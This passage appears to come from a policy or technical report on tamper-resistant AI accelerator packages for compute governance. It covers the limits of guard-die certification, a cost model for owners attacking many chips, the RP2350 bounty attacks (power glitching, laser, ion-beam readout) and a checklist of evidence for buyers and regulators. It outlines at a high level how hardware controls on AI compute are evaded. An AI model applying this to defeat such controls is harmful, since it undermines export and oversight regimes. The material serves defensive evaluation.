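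- a built-in root of trust, with an identity installed in hardware;
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself;
- encryption of the links between accelerators;
- checks that only authorised code runs;
- attestation;
- tamper protection.

Buyers have to negotiate these features before the maker finalises the silicon design. Current products do not fully provide them. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a protected area of the host CPU for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

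The draft mentions links between accelerators but not links between the dies inside one. However, it calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including in the compute cores, which would cover an unencrypted link inside the package. It lets the buyer choose the mechanism and sets no minimum cost of attack. It requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only for the encryptors on connections between sites.

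Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. None of these tests involves attacking a package. SL5 also assumes that the accelerator's owner wants the protection to work. A regulator could reuse the contract terms but would need to run the tests independently of the owner.

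### Why one die's certificate stops at its edge

A laboratory certifies a guard die by testing it under stated conditions. Assembly changes those conditions by adding other dies that share the guard die's power supply, wires that carry its commands, and test routes from the package pins. The certificate also doesn't show that the compute dies carry out the guard die's commands.

An attacker will take the cheapest route. Suppose it costs $20 million to break the guard die, $2 million to tap its link and $200,000 to force the "run" signal inside a compute die. The package offers $200,000 worth of protection, regardless of the guard die's certification.

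The packaging company may also fall outside the evaluation. In ICCC's *Secure Packaging of Chiplets* (2026), a Japanese evaluation consortium argues that Common Criteria must extend its assurance to assembly and test companies, and proposes updating the PP-0084 life cycle to include them.

One certificate can build on another if a laboratory tests the combination. Smartcard evaluators already do this for software on a certified chip. Under FIPS 140-3, if a validated module contains another whose validation lapses, NIST may move the outer module to its historical list as well.

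### Fixed costs and costs per chip

A pass or a rating is hard to compare with what an attacker stands to gain, so it helps to estimate the attack's cost in money. If developing the attack costs F and applying it costs c per device, attacking n devices costs

F + c·n.

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any product. An owner wants to free 10,000 accelerators, and developing the attack costs $50 million, or $5,000 per chip. NVIDIA doesn't publish a price for Rubin, so the table uses $40,000, the top of the range that Jensen Huang gave CNBC for Blackwell in 2024.

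| Cost per device | Total | Total per chip | Share of a $40,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $55 million | $5,500 | 14% |
| $20,000 | $250 million | $25,000 | 63% |

Failed attempts raise the cost. If the $20,000 procedure ruins 15% of the packages, as die replacement did in the particle-physics work, the owner has to buy and attack about 11,800 packages to get 10,000 working chips. The total rises to about $356 million or, for each working chip, 89% of the price.

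A chip's purchase price is only a rough guide to whether an attack is worthwhile. If smugglers sell unrestricted accelerators for $60,000, an owner who already has restricted ones will prefer a $25,000 attack. If no unrestricted ones are for sale, even an attack that costs more than the chip may be worthwhile. The decision also depends on the attacker. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and a $250 million attack cost would stop far more commercial and non-state attackers than nation states. With the $1 billion that SL5 assumes, a state could unlock 47,500 accelerators at $20,000 each, or 1.9 million at $500 each.

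The cost per device matters most when an attack targets many chips. Doubling the fixed cost to $100 million adds $5,000 per chip for an owner with 10,000 chips, but only $500 for an owner with 100,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore want full protection against non-invasive attacks, which scale easily, but accept tamper evidence or a tamper response against invasive ones.

A secret shared between devices, such as common firmware, is the worst design error because it nearly eliminates the attacker's cost per device. Spread over a million chips, the $50 million comes to $50 each. The fixed cost may also fall, since the attacker needs only one success. Ruining 99 packages to read the hundredth would cost about $4 million in hardware. The attacker can then sell the secret to others. Because nobody has to open the remaining packages, inspectors will find no marks on them.

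The weak point of the model is F. An evaluation that breaks the protection on a $1 million budget proves that an attack costs no more than that, but a failed evaluation can't show that an attack would cost $50 million. The maker's figure for F is therefore a judgement, and the buyer should ask what it is based on.

### A public challenge: the RP2350

A maker can get more evidence by inviting outsiders to attack the product. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The secret was in one-time programmable memory, which does the same job as fuses. Raspberry Pi had turned on secure boot and the chip's glitch detectors.

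Nobody won in the first month. The company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year, and in January 2025 it announced four winners with four different attacks:

- Aedan Cullen disturbed the memory's own power supply during start-up, which turned on debugging access that was supposed to be permanently off.
- Marius Muench used a voltage fault to make the permanent boot code run unsigned code.
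- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to defeat the signature check.
- The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to read the stored bits from the memory itself.

The glitch detectors monitored the supply to the main logic, so they offered little protection against a disturbance on the memory's separate supply. A guard die with its own supply pins could have the same problem. IOActive suspected its attack would also work on other chips with the same type of memory, which Raspberry Pi had licensed from Synopsys. Raspberry Pi released a revised chip with several fixes in July 2025, but it couldn't replace the permanent code in chips it had already sold.

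By September 2024, the RP2350 had survived a month of public attack, which was weak evidence that it was secure. An unclaimed prize for an accelerator would be even weaker evidence, because researchers can ruin 100 microcontrollers for about $100, but 100 accelerators would cost them $4 million. A serious test would require the maker to supply researchers with packages.

### Evidence to demand

A buyer or regulator can work through the following list in order. It starts with documents that cost little to check and moves on to tests that destroy packages. A failure in the first three items is reason enough to stop.

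1. **The threat model.** It should name the attackers and what they want. It fails if it excludes physical attacks or, for governance, assumes that the owner is honest.
2. **The scope of each certificate.** It should identify the assembled package, with the revision of every die and the firmware. It fails if it covers only the guard die, or an earlier revision.
3. **A list of every secret.** For each one, the maker should state where it is stored, how many packages it would compromise and how to revoke it. The design fails if extracting a secret from one package helps to unlock others.
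4. **Custody and enrolment records.** They should cover each die from wafer to finished package. They fail if any die was out of supervised hands before its identity was recorded.
5. **Functional tests on packages the buyer picks at random.** The tester should try unsigned firmware, outdated firmware and a guard die from another package, then cut off the guard's messages. The package fails if the compute dies accept any of these substitutes or keep working after their allowance runs out.
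6. **Leakage and fault tests on the assembled package.** The report should state the number of traces and where the sensors were. It fails if the laboratory tested only a bare die, or left out the guard's own supply pins.
7. **An independent attempt to break finished packages.** The report should give the hours, equipment and packages used, with separate costs for the first success and for each repeat. It fails if the maker barred some methods, or if the cost per device is below what an owner would gain.
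8. **Results from packages in service.** They should include false alarms, and inspections of packages that have aged for several years. The evidence fails if the tamper sensors have run only in a laboratory.
9. **A plan for a successful attack.** It should say who can revoke identities, how quickly, and what happens to packages with a flaw in their permanent code. It fails if the only remedy is a firmware update that the owner can refuse.
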